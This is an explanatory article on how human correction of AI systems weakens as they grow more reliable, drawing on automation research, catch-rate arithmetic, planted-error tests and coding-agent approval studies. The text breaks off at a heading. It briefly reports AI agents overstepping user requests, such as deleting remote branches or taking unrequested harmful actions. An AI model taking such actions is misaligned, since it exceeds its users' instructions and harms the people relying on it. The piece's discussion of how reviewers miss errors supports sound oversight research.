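# How Human Correction of AI Weakens as the AI Becomes More Reliable

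## What a correction does and how reliability can weaken it

People supervise many AI systems and can stop them when needed. A driver grabs the wheel, an editor fixes a sentence, or an engineer refuses to let a program run. Each of these is an intervention, which is any act by which a person stops, overrides or corrects an AI system. Companies rely on interventions when a system is good enough to use but still makes mistakes that someone ought to catch. The person has to pay attention to catch them, but has fewer to catch as the system gets better. Engineers encountered this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits long before today's AI.

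In *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (November 2026), DeMattia described Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro, which steers, brakes and accelerates for the driver. The system can take a car through city streets from starting point to destination, but the driver has to keep watching, with hands on the wheel, and take over whenever the car needs it.

A warehouse operator has a similar job. The operator watches a robot arm sort parcels and takes the controls when the gripper closes on the wrong thing. Taking direct control of a vehicle or robot in this way is called a takeover. The driver and the operator are both supervisors, meaning that they watch a system continuously.

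A developer who uses a coding agent, an AI program that writes software and runs commands on the developer's computer, acts as a reviewer, judging individual actions or outputs. The AI company Anthropic built its agent, Claude Code, to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a drawback called "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's plans have by default sent commands to an automated check instead of asking the developer. Claude Code still returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes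 to production infrastructure themselves.

### Preventing harm and teaching the system

An intervention prevents immediate harm, such as a car leaving its lane, a parcel falling, or a command deleting a database. The record of what the system was about to do and what the person did instead can also become training data for the next version.

The same correction can be good at preventing harm and bad at teaching the AI, or the reverse. A driver who brakes hard for a shadow that turns out to be a pothole has prevented harm, but the record of that moment is a confusing example to learn from. Corrections also differ in how much they teach. A developer who rejects a command shows that it was wrong but not what would have been right, while an operator who takes over a robot arm also demonstrates the better movement.

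When a person misses an error, the harm goes ahead and the record shows no intervention, which a learning system may treat as approval.

### Error rate, catch rate and escaped errors

Three quantities describe the arrangement.

- The error rate, p, is the share of the system's actions or outputs that are wrong before any human check.
- The catch rate, q, is the share of those errors that the person notices and stops or corrects.
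- The false-intervention rate, f, is the share of correct actions in which the person intervenes anyway.

Escaped errors are errors that the human check misses, and they make up a share p(1−q) of all actions. If a robot gets 5% of its grasps wrong (p = 0.05) and the operator catches 80% of those (q = 0.8), then 1% of all grasps are escaped errors.

How often the person intervenes is the easiest number to collect, but none of this can be inferred from it. That share is pq + (1−p)f, the good interventions plus the needless ones. A developer who rejects 3% of commands might be facing a 3% error rate, catching every error and never objecting to a sound command, or might be rejecting commands at random and missing 97% of the bad ones.

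Measuring q requires knowing which commands were bad. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers were each shown one plainly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers guarding their own code may well do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the result makes it hard to take the 97% approval rate as a sign of careful review.

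### Noticing, acting in time and doing the right thing

A single catch rate does not show where interventions fail. To correct an error, a person must notice it, act before it is too late, and choose an action that helps. The catch rate q is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each probability is 90%, q is about 73%.

The part of a correction most likely to fail differs from job to job. A coding agent waits for an answer, so a developer who misses a bad command has usually failed to notice or understand it. The driver may notice a problem immediately but not have the second or two needed to steer clear. The warehouse operator can be alert and quick but still jerk the arm and drop the parcel. An alarm would help with noticing but do little for the operator's clumsy handling, so anyone who runs such a scheme wants to distinguish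 failures of noticing, timing and execution.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why all three get worse is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with examples from the flight deck. It starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation removes the conditions people need to do either.

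She used Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies to explain why operators miss faults. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also monitor a system poorly if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers had tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm system breaks. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for the drift until the drift is beyond control.

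Acting in time is hard for someone who has not been controlling the process. A person at the controls has a current picture of the plant in mind, including predictions and decisions already made, but that picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator suddenly called to a fault in an automated plant does not have that time and must act on minimal information. Bainbridge saw no human solution for failures that unfold within a few seconds. She argued that the response to these must be automatic and reliable, and that if this is not possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

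The quality of the action also suffers, because manual skill fades without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, but after long enough as a monitor, the same person will make it swing around the target as a novice would. It is then hard for the operator to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy attempt to fix it. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than average just when they have less. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

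She added a difficulty that applies more to the developer than to the driver. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

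These points are linked to reliability because operators get practice from dealing with errors, and a more reliable system gives them fewer to deal with. Bainbridge observed that where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of experience of controlling and thinking about the process in their ordinary work. The most successful automated systems rarely need a person, so they may need the greatest investment in operator training, which she called perhaps the final irony. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that was laughable, practice on a simulator.

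Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies. She proposed a set of testable mechanisms but did not measure how far q drops for a given drop in p. Her half-hour limit simplifies an effect that later experiments on attention describe in more detail.

### Endsley's automation conundrum

Three decades later, Mica Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) stated the conflict most directly. It described an "automation conundrum" in which adding autonomy to a system and making the system more reliable and robust both reduce the human operators' situation awareness, which is their knowledge of what is going on around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Both changes also make the operators less likely to be able to take over when needed.

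In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) accepted that people often watch a system more closely when one of its known weak spots comes up, but argued that this adjustment fails where it matters most, because people are poor judges of their own awareness. In her meta-analysis of 37 studies, people's ratings of their situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. She also cited a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency, meaning that they checked the automation less often than its failures warranted. Both reports may be honest. Endsley suggested that awareness becomes more variable. It improves when drivers use the freedom to look around and worsens when their attention drifts, and they have no inner signal of which state they are in.

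The accident record she cited is weaker support. One review found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. This is good evidence that the failure happens and can kill, but not that automation made flying more dangerous, because nobody can list the accidents it prevented in the same period.

The conundrum is a claim about q. Whether the person and the system together become less safe is a separate question that can be answered with arithmetic.

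### When a falling catch rate makes things worse

The system again starts with an error rate of 5%, and the person catches 80% of its errors. Suppose the system then improves and, as a result, the person catches only 20%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how improving a system could weaken human correction.

| Situation | Error rate p | Catch rate q | Errors caught per 10,000 actions | Errors escaped per 10,000 actions | Escaped share |
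|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 80% | 400 | 100 | 1% |
| Large improvement | 0.5% | 20% | 10 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Small improvement | 3% | 20% | 60 | 240 | 2.4% |

With the large improvement, the number of escaped errors falls by more than half, even though the person is four times worse at catching them. With the small improvement, the system makes fewer errors than before, but more than twice as many escape. A falling catch rate therefore can't show whether safety has changed unless the error rate is also known.

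There is a general bound. Write p′ and q′ for the new rates. The new share of escaped errors, p′(1−q′), can never exceed p′, because the worst a person can do is catch nothing. So once p′ is below the old p(1−q), escapes fall whatever happens to q. In the example that point is 1%: below it, the operator could fall asleep and fewer errors would escape than before. (This assumes that the person does not add errors by intervening needlessly.)

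Above that point, more errors escape than before if the catch rate falls below the break-even value, q′ = 1 − p(1−q)/p′. The person must still catch two thirds of errors if the new error rate is 3%, and half if it is 2%.

The bound is harder to meet when the person was already good at catching errors. Someone who caught 80% of errors missed a fifth of them, so the system must become more than five times as reliable to outweigh any lapse in that person's checking. For someone who caught 95%, the factor is twenty. The case to worry about is therefore a modest upgrade to a system under excellent supervision.

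The bound counts errors per action, but harm also depends on how much people use the system and how bad each remaining error is. In the large-improvement case, the escaped share falls by a factor of 2.5, so if people give the system three times as much to do, the total number of escaped errors rises. This is a realistic worry, since Endsley counts more functions and longer durations as part of "more automation". On severity, Endsley pointed to what Chris Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, in which automation can improve performance in routine situations and lead to more catastrophic outcomes in unusual ones. If the errors that remain after an upgrade are on average more than 2.5 times as harmful as the old ones, the large improvement increases total harm.

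Even where fewer errors escape and the system is safer, corrections leave it much less to learn from. The operator in the table made 400 useful corrections per 10,000 actions before the upgrade and makes 10 after it. If the operator also intervenes in 1% of correct actions, that adds about 100 needless interventions, so roughly ten in every eleven corrections that reach the training data are mistaken.

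### What the driving levels expect of the person

How serious a lapse is depends on the person's role in the design, and car makers have standard terms for that role. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), only three of which matter here.

| Level | Who drives | What the person must do | If the person does nothing |
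|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The person, while the system steers, accelerates and brakes | Watch the road throughout and intervene without prompting | The person has failed at a duty that the design leaves to the driver |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | Stay available and take over on request | The system may reach safety by itself but cannot guarantee it |
| 4, high automation | The system, within limited service areas | Nothing; the person is a passenger | The system must reach safety by itself |

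The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 3 the system handles the whole driving task, and the person waits for a takeover request, the system's signal to assume control. The time budget is how long the person has to act after that signal. Level 4 differs from Level 3 in guaranteeing that the car can reach safety without the person. A Level 3 car may sometimes pull over on its own after a failure, as SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) explained, but it may have nowhere to go if the failure happens on a bridge with no shoulder.

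A Level 2 driver must notice the error unaided. A Level 3 user has a signal to help with noticing, provided the system detects its own trouble. The harder parts of the catch are then acting in time and doing the right thing after a period of not driving at all.

The levels describe the roles people are expected to play, not how they behave. SAE International states that a driver who neglects to watch the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A car can therefore become far more reliable without changing level. Mercedes's door-to-door system is Level 2, like much simpler systems that only keep the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Its driver must watch the road just as constantly, but there are far fewer errors to help the driver stay attentive.

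## Measuring how many errors the reviewer catches

A company has to measure whether people still do the job the design gives them. To calculate the catch rate q, it must count both the errors people stop and the errors they let through, which nobody noticed at the time.

### Why natural errors are too few

Suppose a coding agent makes one harmful error in 10,000 actions, and its maker wants to see how reviewers handle 1,000 errors. On average, that takes 10 million reviews. A reviewer who judged 500 actions a day would need 20,000 working days, or about 80 years. Eighty reviewers could finish in one year, but the maker would probably have replaced the agent by then.

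Settling for fewer errors gives a vaguer answer. If reviewers catch a share q of n errors, the usual 95% interval for the true rate is approximately

q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n).

At a catch rate of 50%, this is about ±3 percentage points for 1,000 errors, ±5 for 400 and ±10 for 100. Comparisons need more. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% early in a session to 70% late in it, a company needs about 300 errors at each end. (The formula treats the errors as independent. A thousand errors shown to ten reviewers are mostly evidence about those ten people.)

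Measuring the catch rate also requires finding the errors that reviewers missed. Even if reviewers caught nothing, a random audit of 10,000 approved actions would find only about one error. In practice, a company collects the mistakes that someone noticed, and this sample is biased because it leaves out the rest. Anthropic had this problem when it tested an automated check on real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user asked for. It had only 52 cases, all from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%.

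Unnoticed errors may differ in kind from those that reviewers notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily identified faulty output when the failure was visible, but often missed silent defects while remaining confident. A catch rate based on the errors that came to light would overrepresent visible errors and so be too high.

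### Planting known errors

Alternatively, testers can insert known errors into the work and record whether the reviewer catches them. Testers know where every planted error is, so they can count misses as easily as catches. At one planted error per 200 actions, testing the reviewer on 1,000 errors takes 200,000 reviews instead of 10 million.

A planted error must do no harm if the reviewer approves it. With a coding agent, the experimenter can change the text of an approval prompt without changing the underlying command. A car maker can't insert steering faults on a public road, so it needs a simulator or a closed track.

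The planted errors should also resemble the system's own mistakes. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an AI agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a software project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. A reviewer would find such a command harder to refuse than one that wipes a disk, because it looks like part of the job.

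For each planted error, the experimenter records whether the person intervened, how long that took and whether the intervention worked. A driver's late reaction counts as a miss. If someone approves a coding agent's long command half a second after it appears, that is good evidence that they did not read it.

A catch rate is only informative alongside the false-intervention rate f, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every planted error. The best comparison uses correct actions that look alarming, such as deleting a folder the user asked to delete. If a reviewer refuses 14% of both dangerous and harmless commands, the refusals are unrelated to danger.

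The experimenter should report the share of errors caught at each position in the session, because a single average can hide a reviewer who catches most errors in the first ten minutes and almost none in the next three hours. The experimenter should choose the position of each error at random before the session starts.

Planting errors changes how well reviewers catch them. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common, so a catch rate measured at one error in 200 probably overstates how well the same reviewers do at one in 10,000. Frequent planting may also make reviewers more attentive, which is useful but would mean that a surprise test and a permanent programme measure performance under different conditions.

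### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study took a test of this kind. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The dangerous command appeared partway through each session, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The test changed only the displayed text, so nothing dangerous could run.

The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. The automated check, an AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of those 937 and refused the other 137. They also refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

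| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed to pass both the classifier and the human reviewer, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone would have stopped.

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Presumably the commands that got past the classifier also looked more innocent to people. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore somewhat overestimates the safety of a double check.

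The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A developer who works with an agent all day may spend most of it past the fiftieth prompt, so 5% could be the more relevant figure.

The drop may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue or habit, because Anthropic does not report assigning the dangerous command's position at random. Testers who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones, so the late results may include more careless people. Chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic gives no group sizes, but even if only 100 testers had met the command that late and five had caught it, the confidence interval would be about 2% to 11%, well below 17%.

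The study planted only one dangerous command per person, so it can't show how the catches are distributed among testers. Perhaps one tester in seven reads everything and would catch nearly every dangerous command, or perhaps all of them read about one prompt in seven. A company could address the first problem by choosing better reviewers, but it would have to change the job to address the second. Researchers would need to plant several errors per person to tell which is happening.

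### How far the 13.6% applies elsewhere

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers probably took less care because they had nothing at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was plainly dangerous, unlike the mistaken branch deletion.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused sound commands, so some of the 143 refusals may have been luck. If that rate was about 3%, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts in general, then most of the refusals probably happened because the tester noticed a problem.

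Anthropic's commercial interest in the automatic mode is another reason for caution. It promotes the mode by reporting that business customers who use it submit about 25% more finished code changes. The published raw counts make the claim easier to examine. Anthropic's engineers had also conceded that the automatic mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But an AI model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

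An independent experiment had quite different results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions involving email, purchases and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action by hand, another had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules in advance. Yan's counts and differences imply that manual approval stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions, model review about 54% and standing rules about 40%.

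People caught 60% of the bad actions in one study and 13.6% in the other. The participants and interfaces differed, and Yan's participants had practised beforehand on examples of each kind of consequence. But the studies differed especially in how common bad actions were. Nearly four in ten of the actions in Yan's simulated day were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. Supervising a reliable agent is much more like what Anthropic's testers did. Neither figure should be assumed to hold in another workplace.

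### Why approval rates are not catch rates

Most companies have no planted-error results but do have logs of what people approved. Approval rates alone don't measure how many errors reviewers catch, because they also depend on how often the agent errs. A perfect reviewer of an agent that errs once in 10,000 actions would approve 99.99% of them. Anthropic's approval rate for Claude Code was 97%, up from 93% in an earlier report. Reviewers may have grown careless, but the rise could also have come from a better agent, a change in who uses it, or a change in which commands still trigger a prompt once users have saved rules for the others.

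An approval rate limits the catch rate q if the error rate p is high enough. Every catch is a rejection, so people who reject a share r of all actions can catch at most r/p of the errors. If one command in ten were bad, a 3% rejection rate would limit q to 30%. If 3% or fewer were bad, the same rejection rate would not limit q. Approval logs therefore become less informative about the catch rate as the system becomes more reliable.

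Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval before starting work. A plan sets out an approach that users can compare with what they wanted, while a permission prompt shows one technical step out of many. This suggests that people look harder at plans than at permission prompts. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, because the user may have preferred another approach or thought of a new requirement.

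Interruptions are another sign of active supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.) Over a similar range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let every action through automatically rose from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets these changes to mean that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

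That is plausible, but we can't tell from the interruption rate how well they watch. In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help. People who no longer approve each step also have fewer other chances to object. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, in which the agent makes more mistakes, so they could interrupt nearly twice as often and still catch a smaller share of the errors.

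Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. One would expect fewer interventions if the agent improved and supervision stayed equally good, but also if supervision got worse.

### What developers report about their own checking

Surveys can show what people believe they do. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that careful review would defeat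 the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

People try to focus their attention where it matters. In the same survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% when it is unexpected. If this extra care works, reviewers should catch dangerous actions at a much higher rate than their general level of attention suggests. But Anthropic's testers refused so few plainly dangerous commands that its effectiveness in practice is doubtful, although the testers may have been less motivated than the practitioners in the survey.

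People who are careful in one kind of review aren't reliably careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The figure was 67% among the rest, a difference well within chance. Code review is therefore a poor substitute for testing approvals directly, especially since an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace in the finished code.

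Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those aware of none. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A company therefore shouldn't count a security briefing as evidence of good review, though the association doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

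Sometimes the person has nothing useful to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch.

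A planted-prompt test leaves out dangerous commands that run without a prompt. If half of all dangerous commands do so and the person catches 13.6% of the rest, the overall catch rate, q, is 6.8%. A company should calculate q over all the errors its system makes, including those that no person had a chance to stop.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's outputs.

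These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. An ordinary coding assistant would not normally fall under the rule, but a similar test could be used on the oversight of a hiring system.

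How a company could prove compliance is an open question. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast checklists with empirical tests in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor with a checklist confirms that the overseer has been trained and warned about over-reliance, and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The table applies this contrast to four of the duties, using planted errors as the test.

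| What the overseer must be able to do | What might satisfy a checklist | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect anomalies | A training record | Catch rate on planted errors, early and late in a shift |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A written warning | How often people accept a wrong output, compared with how often they make the same mistake unaided |
| Override an output | An override function | Share of wrong outputs overridden, and share of sound ones |
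| Stop the system safely | A stop button | Time from the planted fault to a safe halt |

Wu and colleagues' results on risk awareness are a reason to distrust the checklist, particularly on automation bias. However, Langer and colleagues point out that the empirical approach is expensive, that its results may not transfer from one setting to another, and that some requirements lack a clear right answer. For example, a tester can plant a misread qualification in a job application and know that it is wrong, but planting an unfair rejection is much harder because people disagree about what fairness requires.

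Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, but it requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks", so a company would have to show what its measured rate means for the people affected. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 2% of 50,000 applicants and reviewers catch 40% of those mistakes. That leaves 600 people wrongly rejected, and the company would need to explain why this is acceptable or what else it does for them. It would also have to test reviewers under their normal workload, since a fresh volunteer in a quiet laboratory may catch far more mistakes.

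Technical standards may eventually settle some of this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight published by Germany's standards body, has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, and others on reaction time and overload. DIN's public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026. A system that complied with a finished standard of this type would be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but by October the EU had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

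Langer and colleagues also leave open how often a company should repeat such a test, for example after a system update or a change of staff. An update that makes errors rarer is a good reason to repeat the test, because the old catch rate was measured when reviewers had more errors to find.

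## Predicting how attention falls as errors become rare

No single formula predicts how far the catch rate will fall when a system becomes more reliable, because at least four things can lower it. People detect less the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement). They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). They come to trust a system that has worked so far and check it too little (complacency). They also lose the skill of finding or fixing errors if they seldom practise it. It matters which cause is at work because a rest break may help a tired radar operator but won't restore a doctor's skill at finding polyps.

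### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British aircrew watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay and missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, a person watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies.

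Many later experiments found the same decline. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is therefore closer to the end of the decline than to its start.

People also detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of events. An agent that asks for approval twice as often could therefore get worse review even if its error rate stays the same. The effects of complexity are less consistent. One experimenter found a much steeper decline when people watched three displays instead of one. Others had people monitor 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the watchers missed signals throughout.

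The detection rate can fall even when people are still paying attention. In many vigilance experiments, people also raise fewer false alarms over time, which suggests that they have become more reluctant to report anything.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell bad items from good ones and how readily they call an item bad. Suppose x is a number for how suspicious a command seems to the developer reading it. Its values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for sound commands and on a higher value, d′, for bad ones. The distance d′ is the developer's sensitivity, and the criterion is the value of x above which the developer refuses the command.

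If sensitivity falls, the distributions for faulty and sound commands overlap more, so the developer must either catch fewer errors or refuse more sound commands. If only the criterion rises, the developer refuses fewer of each, so the catch rate q and the false-intervention rate f both fall.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that detections often decline over a session because people come to require stronger evidence before reporting a signal (a stricter criterion). They may start out expecting more signals than actually occur, then adjust as the session goes on. Their ability to tell signals from non-signals (sensitivity) seems to fall mainly in demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or the watcher has to hold something in memory.

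### What an ideal reviewer would miss

A stricter criterion can be the right response to rare errors. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should set the criterion at

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false intervention/cost of a miss).

The first factor in β is the number of sound items for every bad one. The reviewer catches a share q = Φ(d′ − x*) of errors and rejects a share f = Φ(−x*) of sound items, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a sensitivity of d′ = 2.

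| Error rate p | Cost of a miss, in false interventions | Catch rate q | False-intervention rate f | Errors missed per 10,000 items | Needless interventions per 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% | 793 | 793 |
| 10% | 1 | 46% | 1.8% | 539 | 161 |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% | 90 | 5 |
| 1% | 99 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 1,571 |

The reviewer in the third row is as alert and capable as the one in the first, but catches only 10% of errors. At an error rate of 1%, most moderately suspicious commands are sound, so only a very suspicious one justifies a refusal. This reviewer makes 95 mistakes per 10,000 items. With the old criterion, the reviewer would catch 84 of the 100 errors but make 1,587 mistakes, nearly all of them needless refusals. Approving everything without looking would produce 100 mistakes, only five more than this reviewer makes, so the review is barely worth doing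 if a missed error and a needless refusal are equally bad.

In practice, a miss often does far more harm than a false intervention, since a miss can delete a database while a needless refusal wastes a few seconds. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the two factors in β cancel out and the ideal reviewer again catches 84% of errors. But the reviewer also refuses about one sound command in six, which a developer may not tolerate for long.

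Better evidence avoids this trade-off. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and the error rate is 1%, raising sensitivity from 2 to 3 lifts the ideal catch rate from 10% to 49%, and a sensitivity of 4 lifts it to 80%. Rarity alone should therefore have little effect on whether someone who is reading catches an obvious error. The commands in Anthropic's test were plainly dangerous, so a cautious criterion is a poor explanation for the low catch rate, unless the testers reasoned that a miss would have no consequences for them. It is more likely that many didn't read the command.

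### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured the effect of rarity on visual search in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the researchers reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. A reviewer who was ideal in the sense of minimizing total errors would have missed even more. If that reviewer missed 7% of targets and raised false alarms at the same rate when half the images contained a target, they would miss about 53% at a prevalence of 1%. A higher miss rate is therefore weak evidence of inattention until we know what the observers were trying to achieve.

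Experts show the effect too. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped breast-screening images into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and also showed them in a set where it was common. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the other set. Because the cancers were the same, the clinical cases weren't harder to see, though the readers may also have been more careful when they knew they were in an experiment.

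*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, is the best summary of the laboratory evidence. It found that rarity made people's criterion about 1.8 standard deviations stricter and had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Such feedback is rare for a developer who approves commands, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on developers.

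Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items one at a time. As one category became rare, people widened it to include borderline cases. A reviewer of a very reliable system might similarly start objecting to harmless oddities, which would raise f. In searches for a definite target, however, withholding feedback usually only weakened or removed the stricter criterion.

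People can become stricter by demanding more evidence before they call something a target, or by stopping their search sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, eye-tracking studies of baggage screening show that searchers look at fewer objects when targets are rare. Someone reviewing a long script might likewise read only the first ten lines and approve the rest.

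How often reviewers catch an error seems to depend on how rare that kind of error is, as well as on how rare errors are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. When these rare items appeared, players found them 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some rare items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a reviewer who catches most of a coding agent's common errors may be much worse at catching a rare one, such as a disk-wiping command that appears once in a thousand commands.

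### How much of this is mind wandering

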